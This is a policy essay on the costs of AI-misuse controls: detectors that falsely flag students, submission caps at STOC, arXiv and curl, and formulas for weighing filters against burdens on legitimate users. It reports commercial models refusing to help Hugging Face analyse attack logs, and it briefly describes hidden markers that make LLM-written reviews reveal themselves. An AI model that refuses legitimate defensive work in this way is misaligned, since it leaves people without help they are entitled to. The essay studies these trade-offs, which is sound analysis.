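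A detector's settings can matter as much as the choice of detector. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of 969 papers submitted to NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. When the detector scored whole documents, it gave 28.2% of them its maximum AI score. When it scored 100 words at a time, it rated 12.7% as AI with high confidence, or about 150 fewer papers.

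### What happens to a flagged student

In England and Wales, a university has to prove that a student cheated. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator, the ombudsman for student complaints, explains in its *Casework note* that the standard of proof is the balance of probability, meaning that misconduct is more likely than not. The university should share the detector's report and weigh it against other evidence, such as drafts, earlier work and an oral exam. It should also consider whether a disability or writing in a second language might have made the work look suspicious.

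On the figures above, a flag alone would fail this standard at the 1% setting if AI wrote 200 essays, but would meet it if AI wrote 5,000. A university that relied on the second calculation would punish the students who wrote the 200 wrongly flagged essays, and the main evidence against them would be the number of other students who cheated. Asking for evidence about the individual essay avoids this.

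The OIA published six case summaries in July 2025. One student received a zero even though the same software had wrongly flagged one of their earlier essays. The OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* records that it upheld this student's complaint and another from an international student who had failed an oral exam. The international student said that the time since submission had affected their memory of the work, and that they had thought the writing assistant Grammarly was allowed. *Catching the wrong students* (Aformeziem, 2026) describes another case, in which a student admitted using Google to find synonyms and the panel recorded this as an admission of using AI to paraphrase. The university had never considered whether its detector was less reliable for non-native speakers.

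At least one accused student had used AI without declaring it. The student had told examiners that AI helped write their dissertation, and the OIA rejected their complaint. These summaries can't show how common wrongful findings are, because the OIA receives few complaints about AI, even though universities say they are handling more cases internally. The OIA suggests that students may not bother to complain when the penalty is light.

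Overturning even a light penalty can take a lot of effort, as a case in New York shows. Orion Newby, a first-year student with autism at Adelphi University, submitted a history essay on 7 November 2024 after getting help from a tutor in the university's support programme. Ten days later his professor gave it a zero, after Turnitin, a widely used detector, had scored it as 100% AI-generated. Newby denied using AI and provided results from two other detectors that rated the essay as human-written.

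On 3 December the university found Newby responsible and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. The professor then wrote to him that the system seemed to treat students as responsible by default unless they contested the claim again. Newby appealed on 5 December, and the same official who had issued the finding rejected the appeal two days later.

CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reports that Newby's parents hired a lawyer after learning that a second alleged offence could mean expulsion. He sued in July 2025. In January 2026, nearly 15 months after he submitted the essay, the judge annulled the finding and ordered the university to clear his record. According to Marber (2026), in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, the university had ignored his evidence, denied him an adviser and made the appeal meaningless by giving it to the same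 person. The professor's email had also weakened the accusation. CBS reported that the court found Newby had not used AI, but the judge did not decide whether he had, or whether Turnitin was accurate. The order didn't award the tuition and costs he had asked for.

Other students suffer worry and lost opportunities. Dataconomy describes a nursing student whom Australian Catholic University wrongly accused during her final placement, while she was applying for jobs. Wallace (2026) reports in *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments* that a final-year student at the University of Houston-Downtown won an appeal in October 2026 against an F for supposedly AI-generated work.

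Staff also bear some of the burden. If each of the 200 wrongful flags took five hours to investigate, they would spend 1,000 hours on honest students.

Universities disagree about whether detectors are worth the risk of false accusations. Adelphi told the court that its detector was "reliable, accurate and an important tool", according to Newsday. Chambers and Kelley report that many large universities in the US and UK now warn professors against using detectors, but they also cite a 2024 survey in which two-thirds of American teachers said they used detectors regularly.

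### Who can avoid detection

Wang and colleagues reviewed 230 publications and institutional records on AI in scholarly publishing. They warn that a control may go on burdening ordinary users with false positives and compliance rules after more skilled people have adapted to it. The evidence that people can adapt is strong. The humaniser in Karr and colleagues' test hid nearly all the AI writing, and in 2023 a single prompt asking ChatGPT for more literary language cut detection of its essays from 100% to 13%.

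There is much less evidence on how many people disguise AI text. Wang and colleagues found little research that follows authors after a journal or conference introduces a rule. The admissions data suggest that many people don't disguise AI text when nobody checks for it. The programme banned AI but did not screen essays, and in 2025 GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 56% of applicants. If the programme announced that it would screen essays, more applicants would have a reason to use a humaniser.

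Some checks are harder on cheats than on honest people. ICML, another machine learning conference, hid random markers in the manuscripts sent to reviewers who had agreed not to use AI. If a reviewer gave the file to a language model, the marker could cause the review to include a rare phrase or citation. In tests of a similar method, random citations appeared in 98.6% of AI-written reviews on average. An honest reviewer is very unlikely to write the same phrase by chance, whatever their style or first language. People verified the results before ICML punished anyone. The method catches only reviewers who hand over the marked file, and someone who knows about the markers can remove them.

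### What it costs not to check

Undetected cheating also burdens honest people. If employers know that AI could have written much of a graduate's coursework, good grades are worth less to students who earned them. The Office for Students, England's university regulator, and the charity Advance HE published research in November 2026 based on the views of 244 staff and 91 students. Goldbach, citing the BBC, reports that they concluded students can use AI to complete many unsupervised assessments to a high standard, sometimes in minutes. Honest authors also lose out when AI-written papers take up reviewers' time, which is one reason some conferences limit submissions.

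In the admissions study, however, it's unclear whether honest applicants lost places to people who used AI. AI improved the essays, but applicants who used it were less likely to get in than similar applicants who didn't. Their estimated chance of admission was 1.5 percentage points lower for each AI-written essay, or about 3.5 points lower for a typical user. Other differences between the applicants could explain some of this gap.

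The staff had no detector, so the penalty probably came from their own suspicions, which were often wrong. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to rate 100 essays, half of which GPTZero had classified as AI-written. When officers thought an essay was more likely AI than human, GPTZero had classified it as human-written about a third of the time. Officers also gave lower marks to essays they suspected, even after the researchers adjusted for essay quality and GPTZero's classification.

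Banning detectors therefore wouldn't end false accusations. An honest applicant whose style seems artificial may still lose marks on a reader's hunch, with no detector report to challenge. A good detector on a strict setting would make fewer such mistakes than these officers did, provided the university treats a flag as a reason to investigate and not as proof.

Goldbach, who founded a company in this field, recommends assessing how students develop and defend their work. This would make cheating harder without relying on style, but it would burden everyone. Holding a 15-minute oral exam for each of the 20,000 honest essays would take 5,000 hours of examiners' time. Testing a random 5% of them would take 250 hours, and students with an unusual style would be no more likely than others to be questioned.

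## Submission limits at conferences, preprint servers and bug bounty programmes

Conferences, preprint servers and software projects that accept security reports have to deal with whatever strangers send, whereas a university knows roughly how many essays its students will hand in. Writing a paper or a report used to take so long that few people could send many. With AI it can take minutes, but a skilled person still has to check the result. Several of these organisations now limit what anyone may send, including people who never use AI.

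*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) expresses the gatekeeper's problem as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of submissions, L is the expert time each one needs and C is the expert time available. Submissions can grow by a percentage every year, while hiring usually adds a fixed number of reviewers. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. At that rate, doubling the number of moderators would offset only two years of growth.

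### Five papers and a video at STOC

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions in each of 2025 and 2026. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says AI has made it much easier to make progress on important open problems without understanding them. The programme committee feared it would have too many papers to discuss properly, and that some speakers would not be able to answer basic questions about their own results. For 2027 it limited each author to five submissions, put authors' names on papers, made all submissions public and asked for a video about each one. It calls these rules experiments.

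The cap counts every paper that carries an author's name. The theorist Lance Fortnow notes in *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that this might hurt students with an active adviser. If an adviser has worked on eight papers with eight different students, three students have to leave the adviser's name off, wait for another conference or go elsewhere. The adviser still has five submissions, so the students bear most of the burden. The cap also doesn't stop a newcomer from submitting one AI-written paper.

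Naming authors makes it easier to find reviewers without conflicts of interest and makes authors more accountable for their work. But STOC had started hiding names from reviewers in 2023, and unknown authors now lose whatever protection that gave them against reviewers who favour famous ones.

Public submission disadvantages people with unfinished results. They could once submit early and extend the work before publication, because reviewers were not supposed to build on what they read. Fortnow expects some will now hold papers back or use AI to finish them faster. Rejected authors also lose some privacy, since anyone can compare the list of submissions with the final programme. In return, reviewers can use AI tools on the papers without breaching confidentiality, which saves some of the committee's scarce time.

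The videos last 20 to 30 minutes, and an author has to appear on screen. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow AI to help with the slides but not to give the talk. If each video takes four hours to prepare and record, 1,665 videos take authors about 6,700 hours. Four hours is little extra work for someone who spent months on a proof, but someone who got the proof from an AI system in an afternoon may need longer to understand it well enough to explain it. The video is a better ordeal than a CAPTCHA because it burdens the people STOC wants to deter more than it burdens other authors.

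STOC reviewers don't have to watch the videos, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. Fortnow worries that judging papers by their videos will hurt people who aren't native English speakers. Reviewers don't judge production quality, and authors can email the committee chair to ask for an exception to any of the rules, but they will only ask if they know their difficulty counts as a reason.

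Submissions to STOC roughly doubled to 1,665, more than the 1,200 to 1,600 its committee had thought reasonable to expect. Two related conferences with earlier deadlines, SODA and ITCS, grew by 50% and 66%. If three of STOC's 99 committee members had to read each paper, every member would have about 50 to read, compared with 24 if there were 800 papers. The increase doesn't show that the rules failed, because AI was improving quickly and nobody knows how many papers STOC would have received without the rules.

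### How arXiv tightened its rules

Since 31 October 2025, arXiv has posted review articles and position papers in computer science only after a journal or conference has accepted them (*Attention Authors*, 2025). The Decoder reports that arXiv was responding to a flood of such papers, many of them AI-generated. The rule moves some of the checking from arXiv's volunteers to journals' reviewers, and honest authors have to wait for the journal's decision. Stanford authors lose less than most because the Stanford Digital Repository offers to publish their preprints immediately with a permanent identifier.

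Since January 2026, first-time authors on arXiv have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field. Previously, an email address from a university or research institution was enough. Library Learning Space (2026) quotes the astronomer Ralph Wijers, chair of arXiv's editorial council, as saying that the rule is a response to fraudulent submissions. A doctoral student in a large department can ask a colleague for an endorsement, but a researcher at a small college, or one moving into a new field, may have to write to strangers, who have little reason to vouch for them.

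A penalty arXiv introduced in May was better targeted. 404 Media reported that authors face a one-year ban if they leave clear evidence that they didn't check AI output, such as invented references or a chatbot's comments to the user. People who check their own papers carefully have little to fear from this rule when they write alone. But arXiv typically holds all co-authors responsible if they agreed to be listed, according to CERN Courier, so one careless colleague could get an honest researcher banned. Experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) doubted that arXiv could police the rule at scale. A fluent AI-written paper with real references would not contain the evidence needed for a ban.

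On 1 October arXiv limited every submitter, in every subject, to two new papers a month. It kept an older limit of three papers under consideration at once. 闻乐 (2026), writing for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, points out that a rejected paper still uses up part of the monthly allowance. If moderators wrongly reject both of an honest author's papers, the author therefore can't submit another until the next month. Someone with three papers stuck in the queue can't submit another, however long the delay lasts.

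arXiv's submission cap applies to whoever uploads a paper, not to all its authors. The astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round it by having different members submit, which a mathematician who works alone can't do. In its call for papers, STOC had told authors to post their papers on arXiv before the 2 November deadline. The cap would have made that impossible for someone with five single-author papers to post in October. Under STOC's explanation of its rules, the organisers post the papers instead, which avoids the problem.

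In the first month of the cap, arXiv received 42,152 submissions, another record, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4% more than in September, but October is a day longer, so the daily average rose by only 1%. One month is too short to judge the rule, and the cap could reduce moderators' work even if total submissions keep rising. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a fairly small proportion of authors were sending many low-quality papers and taking up a disproportionate share of moderators' time. The cap could stop those authors while thousands of others each send slightly more.

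SocArXiv, a similar archive for the social sciences, used a cruder limit. For around three months from November 2025, it turned away most papers about AI while it wrote a policy, though it considered some empirical studies of AI in society case by case. Its director, Cohen (2026), says the pause was meant to relieve moderators and encourage authors to publish elsewhere. Like Fable's biology filter, the pause affected people because of their subject. It could exclude a sociologist who studied chatbots but never wrote with one, but not someone who used AI to write about housing.

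### Why curl stopped paying for security reports

Bug bounty programmes pay outsiders who find security flaws. The open-source project curl, whose software transfers data over the internet, began its programme in 2019 and ended it on 31 January 2026, after paying more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, said the share of reports that described real flaws had fallen from more than 15% in earlier years to less than 5% in 2025. He wanted to remove the incentive to send poorly researched reports, whether or not AI had written them. The project still accepted reports but no longer paid for them.

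Ending the reward also takes money from careful researchers. Write p for the chance that a report is right, B for the reward, c for the cost of the work, and D for a deposit that the sender loses if the report is wrong. The sender's expected gain is

p × B − (1 − p) × D − c.

The table applies this to a $500 reward. A careless AI-written report is right 4% of the time and takes almost no work. A careful one is right half the time and takes $150 of work. All these figures are invented.

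| Policy | Expected gain from a careless report | Expected gain from a careful report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward only | $20 | $100 |
| No reward | $0 | −$150 |
| Reward and a $25 fee for every report | −$5 | $75 |
| Reward and a $25 deposit | −$4 | $87.50 |

Without a reward, neither careless nor careful researchers have a financial reason to submit bug reports. A deposit makes careless reports unprofitable while leaving careful researchers most of the gain. It works better than a fee because people whose reports are usually right lose less money.

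With a deposit, an ordinary user who stumbles on a flaw and wants no reward would have to risk $25 to report it, and might not bother. Rejected senders would argue about their money, which would take up the time the deposit was supposed to save. A small volunteer project might reasonably decide that dropping the reward is simpler. If good researchers then look for flaws elsewhere, curl's users bear some of the burden, because its flaws stay open for longer.

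### Who each kind of limit keeps out

Gatekeepers can ration their attention in several ways, and they often combine them.

| Limit | People it deters | Honest people it may shut out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cap per person | Those who send many submissions | Productive authors and their co-authors |
| Fee | Those who expect to gain less than the fee | People with little money |
| Deposit | Those whose submissions usually fail | People who can't spare the money, or whose good work reviewers reject |
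| Waiting in person | Those who send many submissions of little value | Disabled people, people who live far away and people who can't take time off |
| Reputation | Unknown senders | Newcomers with good work |
| Invitation | Anyone the gatekeeper doesn't already know | Outsiders with good work |

Fees alone don't stop a rich sender whose submissions are worth more than the fee. They also change what people send. After the European Patent Office began charging for extra claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection, according to a study Naito cites. Caps could have a similar effect if authors put more into each submission, which would reduce V but raise L. That might be an improvement for arXiv, which complains about authors who split one study into several thin papers.

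The machine learning conference ICLR caps submissions according to authors' publication records. For its 2027 edition, most authors could submit up to 20 papers, but those who had never published at a major conference in the field could submit only one. ICLR received about 60,000 submissions, three times as many as the year before. Under this rule, a newcomer with two good papers has to choose between them, while an established author, who can also use AI, may send 20 mediocre ones. Newcomers are, however, probably more likely to misjudge the conference's standards.

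Naito proposes requiring submitters to give up time instead of money, because wealth varies enormously while everyone has the same number of hours. Ordinary submissions would go straight to the reviewers. Anyone who exceeded their allowance, or whose submission was unusually long or complex, would have to wait at an office that checked their identity. A submission at twice the threshold for length or complexity might require a four-hour wait, and each further submission would require its own wait. This process would involve no judgement of the content and take none of the reviewers' time.

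If an hour is worth $30, a four-hour wait costs $120. That would discourage someone from filing a thousand speculative patent applications worth $50 each. It would barely affect a company whose application is worth $10,000, and the company could pay someone else to wait. An inventor who looks after a sick parent might be unable to leave home for four hours.

Naito doesn't recommend waiting as it stands, but treats it as proof that submissions can be limited without judging their content. Any version would need a maximum wait, sessions that people can split up, and waivers for those who can't manage it because of disability, distance or income. Staff who don't review submissions would grant the waivers by formal criteria, with a limit per person so that people couldn't use them to submit in bulk. Patent applicants would keep their original filing date, so they wouldn't lose their place to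 a rival while waiting. An institution should use a simple cap if that is enough.

### An overloaded queue also rations

Naito argues that submission limits should not be compared with the old system, in which anyone could submit and experts considered everything, because that system stops working once there are more submissions than reviewers have time for. People can still submit, but their papers wait longer or get less attention. Dietterich said that good papers on arXiv could be delayed by days or weeks because of other people's low-quality work. Researchers whose papers are delayed this way are already burdened by the excess submissions, and they have no refusal to appeal.

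Less attention also means worse decisions. Naito cites a study of American patent examiners, who get less time per application when they are promoted. After promotion, they searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid. Rushed reviewers may also judge a submission by its author's employer or reputation. That would shut out the same newcomers as a reputation rule, but they would have no published rule to challenge. STOC's decision to show authors' names makes it easier for its reviewers to judge this way if they run short of time.

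The argument supports having some limit when a queue is overloaded, but it doesn't show that a particular limit is fair or strict enough. It is also weak where submissions are growing slowly. Naito simulated a cap that took no resources away from reviewing. When submissions grew by 50% to 100% a year, the cap delayed overload for longer than extra reviewers alone in about 80% of cases, but when they grew by less than 5%, it did so in only 2%. These percentages depend on assumed values, not on data from real institutions.

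Submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold in two years, while those to other categories roughly doubled. A cap on that category alone would have spared most physicists and mathematicians, though some authors would have relabelled their papers to avoid it. To show whether the general cap is worth its burden, arXiv could publish how long papers wait and how often it rejects them, separately for newcomers and established authors, before and after October 2026.

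## Weighing prevented misuse against the burden on legitimate users

A submission cap trades authors' time against moderators' time, so both can be measured in hours. A filter on an AI model is much harder to judge, because it withholds answers from legitimate users to prevent crimes that might never have happened. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) proposes a way to compare the two, and calls the problem the Misuse-Use Tradeoff because nearly every attempt to stop harmful uses also hinders good ones.

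### The Misuse-Use Tradeoff

Anderljung and Hazell multiply two ratios.

Value Ratio = (number of misuses / number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse / average value of a use)

Targetedness Ratio = (share of misuses caught / share of uses wrongly caught) × (average effect on those misuses / average effect on those uses)

The product is the harm a defence prevents divided by the value it destroys, so the defence does more good than harm if the product is above 1. (The paper's prose defines targetedness the other way up, but its equation and the rest of its argument need it this way.)

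Suppose one misuse occurs for every 10,000 honest uses, the average misuse does $2,000 of harm and the average honest use is worth $1. The Value Ratio is then 0.2. Shutting the system down would stop both kinds of use equally, so the Targetedness Ratio would be 1. The product of the two ratios would be 0.2, which means the shutdown would do more harm than good. A filter that blocks 90% of misuses and 2% of honest uses has a Targetedness Ratio of 45, which makes the product 9. It prevents $9 of harm for every $1 of value it destroys. A complete ban makes sense only when the Value Ratio is above 1. Anderljung and Hazell think this is true of DeepNude, an app that made fake nude pictures of people.

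"Protecting Society from AI Misuse: When are Restrictions on Capabilities Warranted?" generally favours acting late, by limiting the damage from a misuse or punishing it, because more of the context is visible by then. Restricting what an AI system can do is less precise, so it can also burden legitimate users. The case for it is strongest where later defences are too weak, the harm is severe and someone can design a targeted restriction. The paper applies this reasoning to three examples: predicting new toxins, creating harmful images and automating spear phishing.

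- **Toxic molecules.** In 2021, two researchers reversed a setting in a drug-design program so that it rewarded toxicity. Within hours, an old laptop produced a list of more than 40,000 toxins. Defending people after an attack is hard, so Anderljung and Hazell favour keeping such programs on the developer's servers, filtering the most toxic results and letting approved researchers apply for them. They also want chemical suppliers to screen orders.
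- **Harmful images.** A filter on image requests might miss a horse in a puddle of red liquid but block a swimmer doing the breaststroke. Anderljung and Hazell expect such filters to produce many more false positives than correct blocks. They prefer watermarks, which let websites label or remove a picture once someone misuses it.
- **Spear phishing.** A fraudulent email written for one recipient can look just like honest marketing. Filtering the AI model would hinder ordinary writing, so the best defence may be in the recipient's email system.

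The journal version, *Protecting society from AI misuse* (Anderljung, Hazell and von Knebel, 2025), is slightly more cautious. It says restrictions are warranted "in some circumstances" when these conditions hold, and adds DNA order screening as an example of a control outside AI.

### A break-even formula

A product of 9 could mean that a defence prevents $9 of harm or $9 million, and the two ratios leave out friction. A comparison in money can include both. On average, a defence is worthwhile if, for each request,

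b × d × (1 − s) × H > (1 − b) × f × (c + t) + k.

The left side is the harm averted. The defence averts harm only if a request is malicious, the defence catches it, and the attacker cannot get the same help elsewhere. The right side is the burden, and it counts a lost dollar the same no matter who loses it. The table defines each part and gives its value for a filter against small-scale fraud.

| Part | Symbol | Value in the fraud example |
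| --- | --- | --- |
| Base rate | b | 1 in 1,000 requests |
| Share of malicious requests caught | d | 80% |
| Share of blocked attackers who substitute | s | 50% |
| Harm averted per catch, if the attacker doesn't substitute | H | $19.30 |
| False positive rate | f | 1% |
| Cost to the user per wrongful block | c | $0.50 |
| Benefit that third parties lose per wrongful block | t | $0 |
| Friction per request | k | $0.001 |

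Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, calculate expected harm as the number of attempts, times the chance that each succeeds, times the harm when it does. For the harm from a successful attempt, they use FBI crime reports for 2024, which record $16.6 billion in losses from 859,532 complaints, or about $19,300 per complaint. If one malicious request in 1,000 would have led to such a loss, the average harm per malicious request is $19.30. They invent the other values, assuming that a wrongful block takes two minutes of the user's time, valued at $15 an hour, and that the friction is a delay of a quarter of a second.

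### Frequent small fraud

The next table shows the result for a million requests, changing one value at a time.

| Change | Harm averted | Burden | Worthwhile? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $7,700 | $6,000 | Yes |
| 70% of blocked attackers substitute | $4,600 | $6,000 | No |
| A wrongful block costs $1 | $7,700 | $11,000 | No |
| The filter delays every request by one second | $7,700 | $9,200 | No |
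| Half as many requests are malicious | $3,900 | $6,000 | No |
| The false positive rate falls to 0.1% | $7,700 | $1,500 | Yes |

The answer in this case depends on several inputs, and modest changes to them reverse it. Even an extra three-quarters of a second matters because it affects everyone. The harm figure could be too low, because many victims never report a fraud, or too high, because a few very large losses raise the FBI average.

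But fraud happens often enough for a company to measure most of these inputs. It could, for example, switch the filter off for a random sample of accounts, as a bank could do with its payment checks.

### A rare catastrophe

Nobody knows how many of an AI company's users are planning a biological attack, or how much harm each of their requests would do, but only the product of the two matters in the formula. Multiplying b × H by the number of requests in a year gives L, the expected annual harm that AI would add without the defence. The filter is worthwhile if d × (1 − s) × L is greater than the annual burden.

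Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated L for a scenario in which AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helps attackers plan. The annual chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker or a very small group might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. This would mean about 12,000 more expected deaths a year, a loss of roughly $100 billion.

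The burdens in this example are invented. Suppose a biology filter takes 20 working days a year from each of 100,000 researchers, at $400 a day. It also wrongly blocks 100 million everyday questions, at a cost of 50 cents each, and delays medical research enough to cause 100 deaths a year. Valuing those deaths at the same rate as Righetti's brings the total burden to about $1.7 billion.

| Change | Annual burden | Expected annual harm from AI (L) | Share of L the filter must prevent |
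| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $1.7 billion | $100 billion | 1.7% |
| Ten times as many everyday questions blocked | $2.1 billion | $100 billion | 2.1% |
| AI adds a tenth as much risk | $1.7 billion | $10 billion | 17% |
| Delayed research causes 2,000 deaths | $17.5 billion | $100 billion | 18% |
| Both of the last two changes | $17.5 billion | $10 billion | Over 100%, so never worthwhile |

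Whether this filter is worth having depends mostly on how much risk AI adds, how much of that risk the filter removes, and what happens to patients who would have benefited from the blocked research. Blocks on everyday questions barely affect the result.

These inputs also have the weakest evidence. Righetti's 90% range for the annual chance of an epidemic in this scenario runs from 0.15% to 13%. Six experts and five skilled forecasters reviewed the work and gave a median of 0.6%. The estimate also leaves out state weapons programmes, which are one of Anthropic's concerns. Anterola and colleagues tried to derive a numerical safety threshold for biology and concluded that the evidence was too thin.

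### Does a large enough catastrophe justify any burden?

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) estimates that a planner acting for everyone would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid an AI catastrophe, even on the low estimates of the danger attributed to the AI researcher Yann LeCun. The calculation assumes that this sacrifice removes the risk completely. No filter does that, so the estimate doesn't mean that almost any burden on a chatbot's users is justified.

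Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, concludes that spending 5% of GDP a year on catastrophic AI risk could be justified, "depending on the effectiveness of such investment". US policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's average output. By the same arithmetic, a measure that only cuts the risk from 1% to 0.99% is worth $1,000 per person, and it is worth nothing if every attacker can switch to another model.

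The argument is weaker still as a defence of a wide safety margin. Suppose a narrow filter prevents 40% of a $100 billion expected harm and burdens legitimate users by $0.5 billion, while a wider filter prevents 41% and burdens them by $2 billion. The wider filter prevents far more harm than it causes, but the narrow one is better because widening the filter prevents only $1 billion more harm and adds $1.5 billion to the burden.

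A defence can also make a catastrophe worse. A biology filter may hinder researchers working on vaccines or disease detection. If the filter makes an epidemic 10% less likely but delays to their work make it 12% deadlier, expected deaths rise slightly, and the larger the epidemic, the greater the increase.

Forecasts give some idea of what safeguards could achieve together. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters about the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. With safeguards in place,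 the estimate fell to 0.4%, an 89% reduction in the added risk.

That is a large effect, but the forecast covers several measures together. The experts assumed that all frontier models had closed weights and protection against jailbreaks, and that companies selling synthetic DNA had to screen customers and orders. The forecast doesn't show how much one company's filter would contribute, let alone how much the filter's safety margin would.

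### The case for wide margins

People who favour wide margins reply that nobody can know these percentages in advance. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (2023) argued that the potential harm from failure in pandemic biology was "arguably too high to take chances". Anthropic gave a similar reason for Fable 5's broad biology filter. It later chose a wider margin for security requests in Fable 5.1 because the model was better at cyberattacks and Anthropic was still working on its classifiers.

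The formula for setting the filter's strictness should use the probability-weighted average of the deaths AI might add, not the most likely figure. Suppose there is a 90% chance that AI adds 1,000 expected deaths a year and a 10% chance that it adds 200,000. The most likely figure is 1,000, but the average is 20,900. Someone who used only the most likely figure would make the filter far too weak.

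Waiting for better evidence is also risky. Most participants in the 2025 survey expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Nobody can recall a pathogen once it has begun to spread, so failing to block a dangerous question is harder to correct than blocking a harmless one, which a developer can unblock the next month.

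These are good reasons to start with a wide margin on a new model, but weaker reasons to keep it, because a developer can learn which blocks are unnecessary, as Anthropic did when it retrained its biology classifier. New evidence can also reduce the estimated danger. A laboratory trial later tested how much AI helped people with practical biology. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the likelihood of a large human-caused outbreak after seeing the results.

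Anderljung and Hazell conclude instead that the size of the harm justifies spending more to make a restriction precise. Better classifiers and faster vetting cost the developer money but reduce the burden on honest people. Restricting more than necessary to allow for uncertainty is cheaper for the developer but shifts the burden to its users.

### When attackers and honest users go elsewhere

When people can switch to another model, a filter prevents less harm but also burdens honest users less. In the formula, s rises when blocked attackers get the same help elsewhere, and c falls when honest users switch, much as it does when a filter offers a fallback. In the fraud example, the filter stops being worthwhile once 61% of blocked attackers switch. If switching is easy enough that a wrongful block costs an honest user 20 cents instead of 50, that threshold rises to 81%.

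A filter therefore matters most, for better and worse, on a model with no close rival.

A restriction may delay attackers and defenders differently because one group may find substitutes faster. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models this as a race. If members of a group find a substitute at a rate of λ a year, the share still without one after t years is e^(−λt). Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. After one year, 39% of those attackers and 50% of the defenders would still lack a substitute, so the restriction would hold back a larger share of defenders. With rates of 0.2 for attackers and 1.5 for defenders, the shares would be 82% and 22%, and the restriction would mainly hinder attackers.

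The model also includes opportunistic attackers, who would misuse an easily available tool but are unlikely to look for another one. Even a removable safeguard can stop some of them. Commey compared four policies, from controlled access to releasing an AI model with few restrictions, across thousands of combinations of assumptions. Each policy was best in some of them. Controlled access was best in 8% to 32% of cases, depending on how widely the assumptions could vary, so the analysis can't show which policy to choose without real measurements.

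The existing measurements are indirect. The UK's AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that leading open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. In its 2025 tests, the gap was six to ten months. In biology, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes an August 2025 test of practical laboratory knowledge in which OpenAI's open-weight model scored only 1.2 percentage points below its best closed model. Closed models have improved a great deal since then, and Anthropic says Fable 5 could give an attacker capabilities unavailable anywhere else. If so, attackers blocked by a biology filter on Fable 5 would be much less able to switch to another model than those blocked by a filter on an older model.

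Downloading a model is easier than running it. The developer of Kimi K3, one of the largest open-weight models, recommends running it on at least 64 specialised AI chips. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that misuse of the largest open-weight models is therefore mainly a risk from well-resourced attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove a model's safeguards, but that highly motivated attackers remain a concern. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, thinks it is impractical to prevent misuse by sophisticated users, who can turn to open models, and recommends concentrating on the damage misuse does.

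Safeguards meant to stop attackers can also obstruct legitimate users. In July 2026 the AI platform Hugging Face was investigating an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent and wanted help analysing more than 17,000 recorded actions. Commercial models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the work with GLM 5.2 on their own machines, which also kept the records private. Commey notes that nobody measured how much time was lost to the refusals. A small hospital under attack might not have its own model to fall back on, while the attacker would need only one model that worked. Hugging Face still recommended keeping the filters on commercial models, but advised defenders to have their own model ready.

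### Using restrictions to buy time

A restriction becomes less useful over time if substitutes improve every few months. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner argues against indefinite restrictions for this reason in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. The best models keep getting more expensive to train, but the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may need only a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. Governments would have to monitor a growing number of people, with decreasing success, to keep a dangerous ability out of reach permanently.

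Toner still wants some restrictions. She calls the time between a dangerous ability's first appearance and its spread an "adaptation buffer", and argues that society should use it to prepare. For biology, her examples include screening DNA orders, detecting outbreaks sooner and stockpiling protective equipment. For cybersecurity, they include helping operators of power grids and other critical systems improve their defences. Restrictions that delay the spread are useful because they give this work more time.

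On this view, a burden is justified only while the delay lasts and someone is making good use of it. Suppose a restriction initially prevents five times as much harm as it causes, and each year half of the attackers who still lack a substitute find one. If the burden stays the same, after about 2.3 years it will exceed the harm prevented. This would take longer if legitimate users were also finding substitutes, but by then the restriction would be preventing less harm.

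A long delay is useless if defenders work too slowly. In Commey's model, suppose selected defenders get a system τ years before everyone else. If they put protections in place at a rate of μ a year, and attackers find a substitute at a rate of λ, the chance that the defenders finish first and within the window is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

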